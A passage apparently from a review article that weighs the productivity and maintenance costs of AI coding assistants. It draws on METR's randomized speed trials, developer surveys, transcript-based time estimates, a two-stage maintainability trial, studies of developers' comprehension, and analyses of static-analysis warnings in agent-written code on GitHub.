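All of these benchmarks also leave out human readers. An agent does the later work in every case, and the result is a pass or a fail, perhaps with a token count. Patel and colleagues considered having people work on the agents' code but judged it infeasible to recruit enough developers. This is a serious gap, because people still do most of the later work on agent code in the projects that researchers have examined. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that people make almost nine in ten of the later commits that modify it. Reading a 240-line function full of repeated branches could take a person an afternoon, though it may add only a few cents to the cost of running an agent.

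## Randomized trials of working speed, and what developers report

Several researchers have measured developers' time, which benchmarks leave out, by giving developers real work and randomly deciding when they may use AI. Without random assignment, the comparison would make AI look better than it is, because developers normally use AI on the jobs they expect it to do well.

### METR's trial in early 2025

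*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers working on open-source projects they knew well, having contributed to them for five years on average. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Since every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill mostly cancel out. The trial covered 246 issues, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

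Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers could always have left the AI switched off, so they must often have used it when it slowed them down. Their belief that it helped is also surprising because the main result uses times they reported themselves. METR also had screen recordings of much of the work and labelled 143 hours of them in detail. The developers misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Someone who spends 119 minutes on a job and thinks AI saved 20% must imagine that it would have taken about 149 minutes by hand. Nobody sees that second number in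 ordinary work, so a developer can keep honest records and still be wrong about it.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other nine. They couldn't completely rule out that the experiment itself had contributed. They also warned against applying the result to other settings or later models, and the tools in the trial are now nearly two years old. Experts working on large, familiar projects may have had less to gain from the tools than most programmers. Earlier laboratory experiments had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks. The 56% came from writing a very basic web server, and such servers were probably common in the models' training data.

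### What the clock counted

The trial counted more of the work behind a contribution than a benchmark does. Developers reported the time they spent on each issue up to the pull request, and then the time they spent on changes the reviewer requested. Time spent correcting the AI's output and bringing it up to the project's standards therefore counted against the AI. For the few issues that were never reviewed or never merged, METR filled in the average post-review time for the same condition.

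The trial did not count the reviewer's time. Suppose AI saves 20 minutes for the developer who writes the export button, but the code is longer and takes the reviewer an extra 30 minutes to read. The trial would record a gain, although the project has lost 10 minutes. The trial also left out the computing bill and everything after the merge.

In the cost model's terms, Becker and colleagues measured most of P, the production cost, and the author's share of R, the review cost. They didn't measure later upkeep or the benefit to users. A 19% slowdown could still be worthwhile if AI led developers to write better tests that saved work later, and a speed-up could still be a net loss, which is why researchers in some trials now give the finished code to a second developer. But this trial found no initial time saving to offset later work, since a job that would have taken two hours without AI took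 about 23 minutes longer to reach merging.

### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and the same basic design. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
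|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

For the returning developers, the estimate moved from a slowdown to a speed-up, but both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It considers its data very weak evidence of the size of that increase, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

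Some developers declined to take part because random assignment would stop them from using AI on about half of their tasks. They were probably the people who gained most from it, so the speed-up estimated from the remaining developers is too low. Cutting pay to a third of the earlier rate probably made the problem worse, since fewer people will accept slow, tedious work for that money.

Among the developers who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

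A few such tasks can change the result greatly. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI cuts eight of them from 2 hours each to 1.8, and the other two from 20 hours each to 2. The total falls from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the first eight to the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. The abandoned tasks were probably the slowest to do by hand. Leaving them out makes the average no-AI task look quicker than it should, which again understates the speed-up.

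The remaining problems could push the estimate either way:

- Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. If they counted the whole wait, the trial overstates the time with AI. If they forgot the minutes they spent checking on the agent, it understates it.
- The finished work differed in quality. A developer might write more tests and documentation with AI, or accept code they liked less. The trial compares only the times, so it treats both results as equal.
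- Developers said they took on different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, favouring work that agents do well. Time saved on those tasks may not be a good guide to the value gained.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. That seems right for the time saved on work people now do with AI, but the estimates aren't necessarily a lower bound on the value gained. In the example above, the 67% saving is real only if the developer would otherwise have spent 40 hours on the two long tasks. If they would have skipped them, AI saved 1.6 hours on the other eight tasks, and the developer spent 4 hours getting two extra results that may or may not have been worth the time.

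### Comparing two models instead

One way to avoid these problems is to let everybody use AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model.

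People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This design removes the main reasons for refusing to take part or holding tasks back, because participants don't have to work without AI and don't choose the task. Counting only a person's active time also avoids having to decide how to treat the minutes when an agent works alone.

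But we can't tell from the pilot how much faster people are with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 doesn't help at all on this task, Fable 5 makes people 1.8 times as fast as they would be by hand. If Opus 4.6 makes them 1.5 times as fast, the figure for Fable 5 is about 2.7.

A speed-up measured this way can also exaggerate a small difference in results. Suppose people using Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time by 48% in the first 4.4 hours, and by another two percentage points in the rest of the day. A model that reached 50% after 4.4 hours would count as 1.8 times as fast, although the scripts would have been almost equally good at that point. Whether this matters depends on how quickly people's progress slowed.

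The task was also well suited to agents, because a program can measure its own running time and an agent can keep trying until the script runs faster. An optimized script can still be very hard to read or change, and the speed-up does not measure this or how long a colleague would need to review the script.

### Counting output instead of time

Other researchers have measured output, such as completed pull requests. Cui and colleagues did this in field experiments inside companies, where a random group of developers got access to an AI coding assistant. Becker and colleagues cite increases of 14% to 51% in field studies that counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, whereas they found a 19% slowdown in their own study.

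Counting output over weeks has some advantages. Developers don't have to list tasks in advance, so they can't hold any back, and the count includes work that they did in parallel or would never have started without AI. Companies can also include far more developers than METR could afford to pay by the hour.

AI can change how much work goes into each unit. A developer who used to submit the export button as one pull request might submit the file writer, the button and the tests separately, which triples the count without adding anything for users. The same feature can also take more lines of code. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin toss. The two kinds of result don't contradict each other, because a fixed job can take longer while the number of pull requests goes up. A rise in completed pull requests also doesn't show how much more software a firm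 releases.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares models by output counts. On 12 June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that affected both.

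With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also looked at six upgrades to newer Claude models in 2026. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests in the following week than developers who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

These small differences are hard to interpret because the merge rate had almost no room to rise. In the week before each upgrade, the developers who were about to switch already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days. Hua also examined 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study and found that their own authors had merged 95% of them, while 90% had no approval from another account. The typical pull request was merged in under half an hour. In most of these projects, a merge shows little more than that the author was satisfied. If a weaker model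 had produced code that was harder to maintain, the merge rate would probably have been the same.

The weekly count is more informative. It suggests that upgrading to a newer model doesn't come close to doubling the number of pull requests people merge in the first week. But it counts a small fix and a difficult feature equally, and it doesn't record how long the developer worked. So the title claims more than the data can support. METR's 1.8-fold speed-up came from one long, difficult task on which a stronger model had room to do better, whereas much everyday work may already be easy enough for the weaker one. After Fable 5 came back, its former users named it on only 27% of their pull requests, perhaps because they didn't think they needed it for the rest.

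### What developers say

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover all of a person's work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. For value, its questions included how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement.

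The median gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across these different wordings, compared with 3 times for speed. With one of the wordings, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

Several things cast doubt on these figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may be keener on AI than the rest. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly matching answers but didn't. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they know about the earlier trial or because they do different work. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two value questions. It could check the public output of two of them, and is confident that both had overstated the value.

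The retrospective figure for March 2025 is also higher than the early trial would suggest, since that trial found a slowdown at about the same time. Both results could be true because the respondents were different people doing different work, but the trial participants also overestimated how much AI helped them.

Participants in the early trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them 0.84 times as fast, about two-thirds of what they believed. If the survey respondents overestimated by the same proportion, the threefold speed-up they reported was really about twofold. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same error from different people using much better tools, but the error would have to be much larger to turn a reported tripling into a slowdown.

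### Estimating time savings from transcripts

METR also tried to estimate time savings from the records that agents keep of their sessions. It collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January 2026. The method compares two estimates for each person and day:

1. An AI model reads a shortened version of each transcript and estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Failed attempts, abandoned work and fixes for the agent's own trivial bugs count as zero.
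2. The time with AI is the number of ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. If they had several sessions running at once, the period counts only once.

Dividing the first estimate by the second gives a time-saving factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging at least 2.3 active main sessions, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. METR's trials timed each task separately, so they mostly did not capture parallel work.

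METR treats the factors as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. The AI's estimates of how long the work would take by hand were typically within two to three times of human estimates, but they were too high in most of the 34 cases METR checked. Several of the staff guessed their own time savings for a few days, and their guesses were lower than the calculated savings. The method can also miss work that a later session undid. If someone spends half an hour reading the agent's code without typing anything, the method adds nothing to the time with AI, although such careful checking may be most of the human work left. The transcripts also don't include a colleague's review or later repairs.

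The factors also apply only to work done with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with AI at four times the speed and another four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would take 20 hours, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5. But if the researcher's old day was also half coding and half meetings, the work done in it would now take five hours, a gain of only 1.6 times. Which figure is right depends on whether the researcher needed four times as much code.

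### Why time saved exceeds value gained

METR (2026) defines three kinds of uplift, or gain from having AI. "Old tasks" are what someone did in a typical day before AI, and "new tasks" are what they choose to do now that they have it.

Uplift on old tasks = (time the old tasks took without AI) / (time they take with AI)

Uplift on new tasks = (time the new tasks would take without AI) / (time they take with AI)

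Uplift in value = (value of a day's work with AI) / (value of a day's work without AI)

Under some simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value is at least the uplift on old tasks and at most the uplift on new tasks. People with AI can at least do their old tasks faster, and they can usually gain more by shifting their time towards work that has become much quicker. But they used to do less of that work because more of it wasn't worth the time, so valuing all of it by the hours it would have taken before exaggerates its value.

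METR's example is an engineer with an eight-hour day, split evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so increasing only one of them brings diminishing returns.

| Measure | Pull request falls from 1 hour to 30 minutes | Pull request falls from 5 hours to 1 hour |
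|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 times | 1.67 times |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 times | 2.24 times |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 times | 3.00 times |

In the right-hand column, the engineer used to write four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now writes four of each. The new output would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the time saving is threefold, but the value rises only 2.24 times, from 1.79 to 4. The pattern that survey respondents reported, with three times the speed and up to twice the value, is therefore quite believable, even if both numbers are too high.

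The difference can be much larger for tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quick, which METR's researchers call "Cadillac tasks". Tom Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that the time saved on such tasks can exceed the value gained by an arbitrarily large factor. One of the two started building personal apps once a Claude model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would previously have taken months of effort, but he had built almost none, which suggests they weren't worth much to him.

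Suppose a researcher spends one hour having an agent build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. If the researcher could have built it earlier and chose not to, it was presumably worth less than 20 hours of work. Building it now suggests that it's worth at least one. A time-saving calculation would give a gain of 19 hours, but the true gain before maintenance could be anywhere from 0 to 19. If the dashboard is worth three hours and takes another four to maintain over its life, the researcher ends up two hours worse off.

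Such tasks seem to be common. In the transcript study, one of the seven staff judged that 3.5 of eight pull requests were work they wouldn't have done without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. If that share held for someone with a time-saving factor of 4, and the extra work were worthless, the factor would fall to about 2.1. The extra work presumably had some value, so the true figure for that person's AI-assisted work would be between 2.1 and 4.

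The ordering of the three measures also depends on people knowing which tasks AI speeds up. METR acknowledges that the ordering can fail if they don't, and the participants in the early trial didn't. Someone who shifts their time towards work that only feels faster with AI could gain less value than if they had kept their old tasks.

The example also leaves out upkeep. In the left-hand column of the table, the engineer writes eight pull requests a day, up from four. If maintaining the extra code eventually takes an hour a day, only seven hours are left for new work, and the gain in value falls from 41% to about 24%, which is below the 33% uplift on old tasks that was supposed to be the minimum. If agents do most of the upkeep and it takes only 15 minutes of the engineer's day, the gain is still about 37%.

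## Trials of later maintenance and of understanding

METR's speed trials timed work only until the code was merged. Researchers can measure how much work the next change takes a person by adding a second stage in which different developers take over the finished code.

### The two-stage design

In the first stage, some developers would write the export button with AI and others without. In the second, new developers would each get one of these versions at random and add the tax-number column. They would not be told who had written the code, because knowing that AI had helped might make them read it more suspiciously or blame it for their own delays.

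Suppose the column takes 20 minutes longer on average in the AI-assisted versions. Those 20 minutes are extra upkeep, already in the unit the cost model uses, so nobody has to convert a code score into hours or rely on a maintainer's forecast.

### Echoes of AI

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first randomized trial of this kind. They had already published the design in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), so they couldn't choose their main comparisons after seeing the results.

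The trial had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, who worked remotely on a Java recipe-search web application of about 2,500 lines. In the first stage, participants submitted 76 solutions for a feature that made the search take time into account. In the second, 75 other developers extended this work to take cost into account as well.

Developers using AI produced 39 of the first-stage solutions, and developers working without it produced 37. Borg and colleagues did not assign developers to these groups at random. They put people who already liked working with AI in the AI group, because people forced to change their habits might have broken the rules. The AI group could use any assistant, most commonly GitHub Copilot, followed by ChatGPT and Cursor. Nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

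In the randomized second stage, 40 developers started from AI-assisted code and 35 from code written without AI. All the starting versions had passed the project's acceptance tests, and none of these developers could use AI.

The median time to finish the first task was 30.7% shorter for AI users. A randomly chosen AI user would be faster than a randomly chosen non-user about 71% of the time (Cliff's delta −0.42). For habitual AI users, the paper's statistical model estimates a reduction in time of 56% to 60%, depending on which passage of the paper is used, with an interval from 31% to 77%. Some of the difference could reflect who chose to use AI, although the AI group had slightly more Java beginners.

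The second stage showed no clear difference on any of the four main outcomes:

| Outcome of the second task | AI-assisted starting code | Other starting code | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of code lines that the tests run | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
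| Mean self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

Despite the 37-minute advantage, times varied so much that a randomly chosen developer with AI-assisted code would finish sooner than one with other code only about 54% of the time (Cliff's delta −0.079). After adjusting for the first developer's Java skill and AI experience, Borg and colleagues estimated that code by habitual AI users took 12.6% less time to extend, with an interval from 46% less to 33% more, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The estimated probability that AI-assisted code was quicker to extend was 76%, but it fell below 40% when they started from a pessimistic assumption about AI.

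Developers who took over AI-assisted code made an already complex function more complex in 55% of cases, often by extending a long condition, compared with 31% for developers who took over code written without AI. They also removed complex functions more often, in 20% of cases compared with 9%. These habits might add up to a real difference in either direction over many changes, but the trial followed only one.

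### How large a loss the trial could have missed

At the unfavourable end of the interval, AI-assisted code takes 38 minutes longer to extend, which is 22% of the other group's median time. Suppose the first task takes three hours by hand and AI saves 30.7% of that, or 55 minutes. If every later change took 38 minutes longer, the total extra time would exceed the saving by the second change. The trial can't rule this out, or the opposite case, in which every later change saves more time.

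Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second stage but got 75, which gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. A loss that large would make roughly three-quarters of the people with AI-assisted code slower than the average person with other code. The trial had only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large loss but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

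The times were also an imprecise measure of how hard the code was to change. About half of the participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with people's own estimates to the nearest half hour. Participants spent much of the time installing software and learning unfamiliar Java tools. One participant, whose time was an hour and a half, thought the code changes had taken less than five minutes. Code that took twice as long to change would have added only about 5% to that person's total.

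Dropouts could also hide a loss. Borg and colleagues assigned 225 people to the second stage, and a third of them submitted a valid solution. Many of the rest probably never started, but the comparison leaves out anyone who gave up because the inherited code was confusing.

The trial provides even less evidence about bloated code. The typical AI user added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the typical developer without AI. But four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, and one added 10,788, mostly comments, tests and a styling library. No one working without AI added more than 660. One of the four, who let AI do most of the work, produced 3,094 lines with the highest CodeHealth in the first stage, but no second developer submitted a valid extension of that code. Sjøberg and colleagues' study of four Java systems suggests that extra code like this can add maintenance work even when each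 file is clean.

Borg works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, and three of the other researchers work for a consultancy that sells AI-accelerated development. But the main result doesn't depend on the CodeHealth score, and the researchers had expected AI to help.

Borg and colleagues collected the data between October 2024 and January 2025. The AI users in the first stage mostly worked with tools that completed or suggested code, whereas an agent can now build the whole feature. Current models probably write better code, but their users may read less of it. Today the second developer would usually have an agent as well. The application was also only 2,500 lines long, so developers had few chances to make a bad architectural decision.

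No trial since then appears to have given agent-written code to new human developers. The most similar 2026 experiment, by Patel and colleagues, gave the code to agents instead. A version with human developers would need about 390 people in each group of the second stage alone to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability.

### Learning less while the work gets done

In the two-stage design, the second developers have never seen the code before, so the trial can't measure whether the first developer would have understood it better after writing it by hand. That understanding is valuable if the same person later has to fix the code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) uses the term "individual cognitive debt" for a person's lack of the understanding needed for a particular task. A developer can have this debt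 even when the code is perfectly clean.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well developers learn a new tool when they use it with AI help. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Everyone could search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and produce complete, correct answers. All the developers then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

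The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67% (p = 0.01), according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, probably because the group without AI had more practice. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group.

The AI group took roughly 23 minutes and the group without AI took 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. That gap probably understates the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI saved significant time, partly because people without it struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints for the main study, which made working without AI easier.

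They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
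| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for explanations prevents the loss. Those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from only two people. A trial could test whether asking for explanations helps by randomly telling some AI users to do it.

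The loss of understanding may also depend on the kind of work. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) tested people changing an unfamiliar codebase. GitHub Copilot helped them pass more tests without a matching improvement in understanding, though the study doesn't report that their understanding fell sharply. Oertel and colleagues cite another experiment, with 21 people, that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. Experiments this small could easily miss a moderate loss.

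### Finding faults in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues ran a test closer to program maintenance than a quiz about a library is. They had 35 students, academics and professional developers look for faults in code they had just produced. Each person wrote one short Java function by hand and another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each person's own two functions, such as a reversed condition, and five in a ready-made version of the third.

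| Code | Time to write | Time spent looking for faults | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 2 min 3 s | 88.5% |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 2 min 33 s | 80.0% |
| Never seen before | – | 4 min 8 s | 66.9% |

AI saved about 10 minutes of writing and added 30 seconds to the search, so it would take 20 such searches to use up the time saved. The missed faults could matter more. Out of four planted faults, people missed on average about a third of a fault more in the AI-assisted code. If each missed fault later takes 30 minutes to trace and fix, the extra misses add 10 minutes and cancel the saving after one search. The usual loss would be much smaller, however, because real functions of this size rarely contain four faults.

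People who copied more of the assistant's code, or pasted in more of the task description, took longer to find each fault. Ten participants said they checked the assistant's code only superficially, and one described stopping as soon as the tests passed and leaving any problems for later.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. A randomly chosen group used an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

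The agent users built more complete games in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did slightly better at adding the new features, apparently because they started from a better game. Among students whose first versions were equally complete, the agent users did worse at adding the features.

That last comparison is weaker evidence because it is no longer randomized. A student who completed the game with only the chatbot was probably a stronger programmer than one who completed it with an agent, and a 12-question background quiz can't fully adjust for this. On the comprehension questions, agent users did worse at recognizing what was in their code and explaining its purpose, but there was no clear gap in predicting what would happen if a piece of code changed. Those prediction questions are probably the closest to maintenance, where the developer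 has the code on screen and needs to predict the effect of an edit.

### What remains months later

None of these experiments tested people months later. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately after the tasks, so it shows that people who rely on AI can finish a job knowing less about the tools they used. They may then be slower to debug similar code without AI. But a 17-point gap on a quiz can't be converted into hours of maintenance, and nobody knows how much of the gap would remain after a few weeks of working with the library.

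*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) has the longest follow-up of the studies here, testing students' recall again after 48 hours. Students who had used ChatGPT scored higher on the programming tasks (89% vs. 69%) but lower on recall straight afterwards (41% vs. 53%). Two days later their recall had slipped to 39%, still below the other group's, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they had forgotten.

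The advantage of having written the code by hand probably shrinks over months. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people attributed finding 59% of the faults they found in handwritten code to remembering the original, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code. As those memories fade, both kinds of code become more like unfamiliar code, which took about twice as long per fault as AI-assisted code. If someone else does the later work, as in Borg and colleagues' trial, the author's understanding helps only if that person can ask the author. Lost understanding therefore probably matters most soon after the merge, or where one developer maintains the same code for years.

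AI can also reduce the work of understanding code. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), practitioners describe using it to explain code they don't understand, although a plausible explanation doesn't always lead to lasting understanding. Others don't try to understand the code. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes giving the agent a bug that nobody on the team can diagnose, letting it fix the bug, and then running the regression tests. This can take little effort as long as the agent succeeds and the tests cover the behaviour that matters. When the agent fails, someone has to learn the code from the beginning, possibly during an outage.

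## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

Experiments can follow code for a few hours or a few tasks, while public repositories show what people and agents did to agent-written code in the months after it was merged. But nobody randomly assigned the work in these repositories to people or agents, and the records of who wrote what are unreliable, so the results depend heavily on how researchers identify agent code and what they compare it with.

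### Identifying agent-written changes

Agents often leave traces that identify their work. Some commit from their own accounts, such as `devin-ai-integration[bot]`, while Claude Code normally adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) notes that "(aider)" appears after the names of developers using the tool Aider. Many researchers start from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub, identified by signs like these and by branch names.

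Traces of an agent's authorship are easy to lose. Users can replace Claude Code's signature with any text and turn Cursor's off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, *Agent or Human?*, 2026). Squashing a pull request's commits into one may remove the co-author line (*Agents on the Patch Path*, 2026). Code that an agent writes and a developer commits by hand may leave no trace. For these reasons, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) treats detected AI use as a minimum.

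AIDev also mislabels some human work as agent work, and some agent work as human. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them and shared the work with a person in 21.8%. A person had done all of it in 6.2%, and the rest were unclear. Of AIDev's 6,618 "human" pull requests, 5.0% contain explicit signs of an agent. This mixing probably makes agent and human code look more alike than they are.

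Software can't yet reliably identify agents' commits when they are unsigned. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from 7.8 million commits and trained detectors to pick out the agents' work. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in the test data. When the best detector flagged a commit as an agent's, it was right only about a third of the time, although some of its apparent mistakes may have been unsigned agent work. People can't always tell either. The maintainer of one media player closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines, calling it probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion, and the commits don't show who was right.

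### Following the code and choosing a comparison

Six months after a project merges an agent's export button, a researcher could check whether any of the agent's lines have changed, whether a static-analysis warning in them is still there, how many commits have touched the file, or whether somebody has merged a fix for the code. These measures can give different results. For example, if a developer has added a tax-number column to the export, the file has a new commit and some changed lines, but nobody has repaired a fault.

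Line numbers are an unreliable way to track code, because line 40 becomes line 55 when someone inserts 15 lines above it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman's team checked 299 lines by hand and found that a tracker relying on line numbers was right about 36% of the time when it reported a change, compared with about 99% for one that followed each line through moves and renames. Correctly recorded changes can also be trivial. Almost 19% of the edits to line contents altered only spaces and indentation.

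Researchers usually compare agent-written code with code that people added to the same projects over the same period, because some projects rewrite their code far more often than others. This doesn't control for the kind of work each did. Developers may keep the hardest or most important jobs for themselves, in which case the agent's code would need less attention whatever its quality.

### Warnings that stay in the code

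In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked static-analysis warnings from 302,579 commits with AI signatures in 6,299 repositories. They ran the same tools on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files just before and after each commit. They counted a warning as introduced by the commit if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the warning was still in the latest version of the project.

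The commits introduced 484,366 warnings:

| Kind of warning | Share of all warnings | Commits introducing at least one | Common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell | 89.3% | 25,740 | Catching every possible error in one place |
| Correctness | 6.0% | 1,650 | Using a variable that nobody has defined |
| Security | 4.7% | 5,142 | Building a file path in an unsafe way |

About 9% of commits introduced at least one warning, and those commits averaged more than 17 warnings each. Only about one commit in 200 introduced a correctness warning. The share of commits that introduced any warning ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but people may use these tools for different jobs, so these rates don't rank the tools by quality.

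Of the 464,900 warnings that Liu and colleagues could follow, 22.7% were still present in the latest version. The share was 21.3% for warnings less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months, which suggests that many warnings disappear early and the rest tend to stay. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, for example, Devin wrote code that passed an undefined variable, `cache`, which would crash the program whenever that code ran. The maintainer removed the variable 42 days later.

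The 22.7% figure is rough. Warnings count as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, even if nobody meant to fix them. Liu and colleagues also scanned every branch of each project, and warnings on a branch that the project later abandoned would look resolved too. They checked 99 warnings by hand and found that about 14% weren't real problems and that the survival label was wrong in about 15% of cases. Their accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 had survived, about twice the overall share, so the sample may not have been typical.

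Liu and colleagues also had no human baseline, because they didn't think they could build a reliable one, so neither the 9% nor the 22.7% shows that agents do worse than people. The same AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, 439,817 compared with 432,748. But they added about one and a half times as many security warnings as they removed, and they also added more correctness warnings than they removed. This increase in security and correctness warnings matters more for the cost model than the decrease in code smells, because an undefined variable can stop the program, while an unused one may never take up anyone's time.

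### Fixes in the first month

A fix shows that somebody thought a change needed correcting, whereas a warning may never cause trouble. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for fixes to 6,774 agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones, all merged in popular projects in the AIDev dataset.

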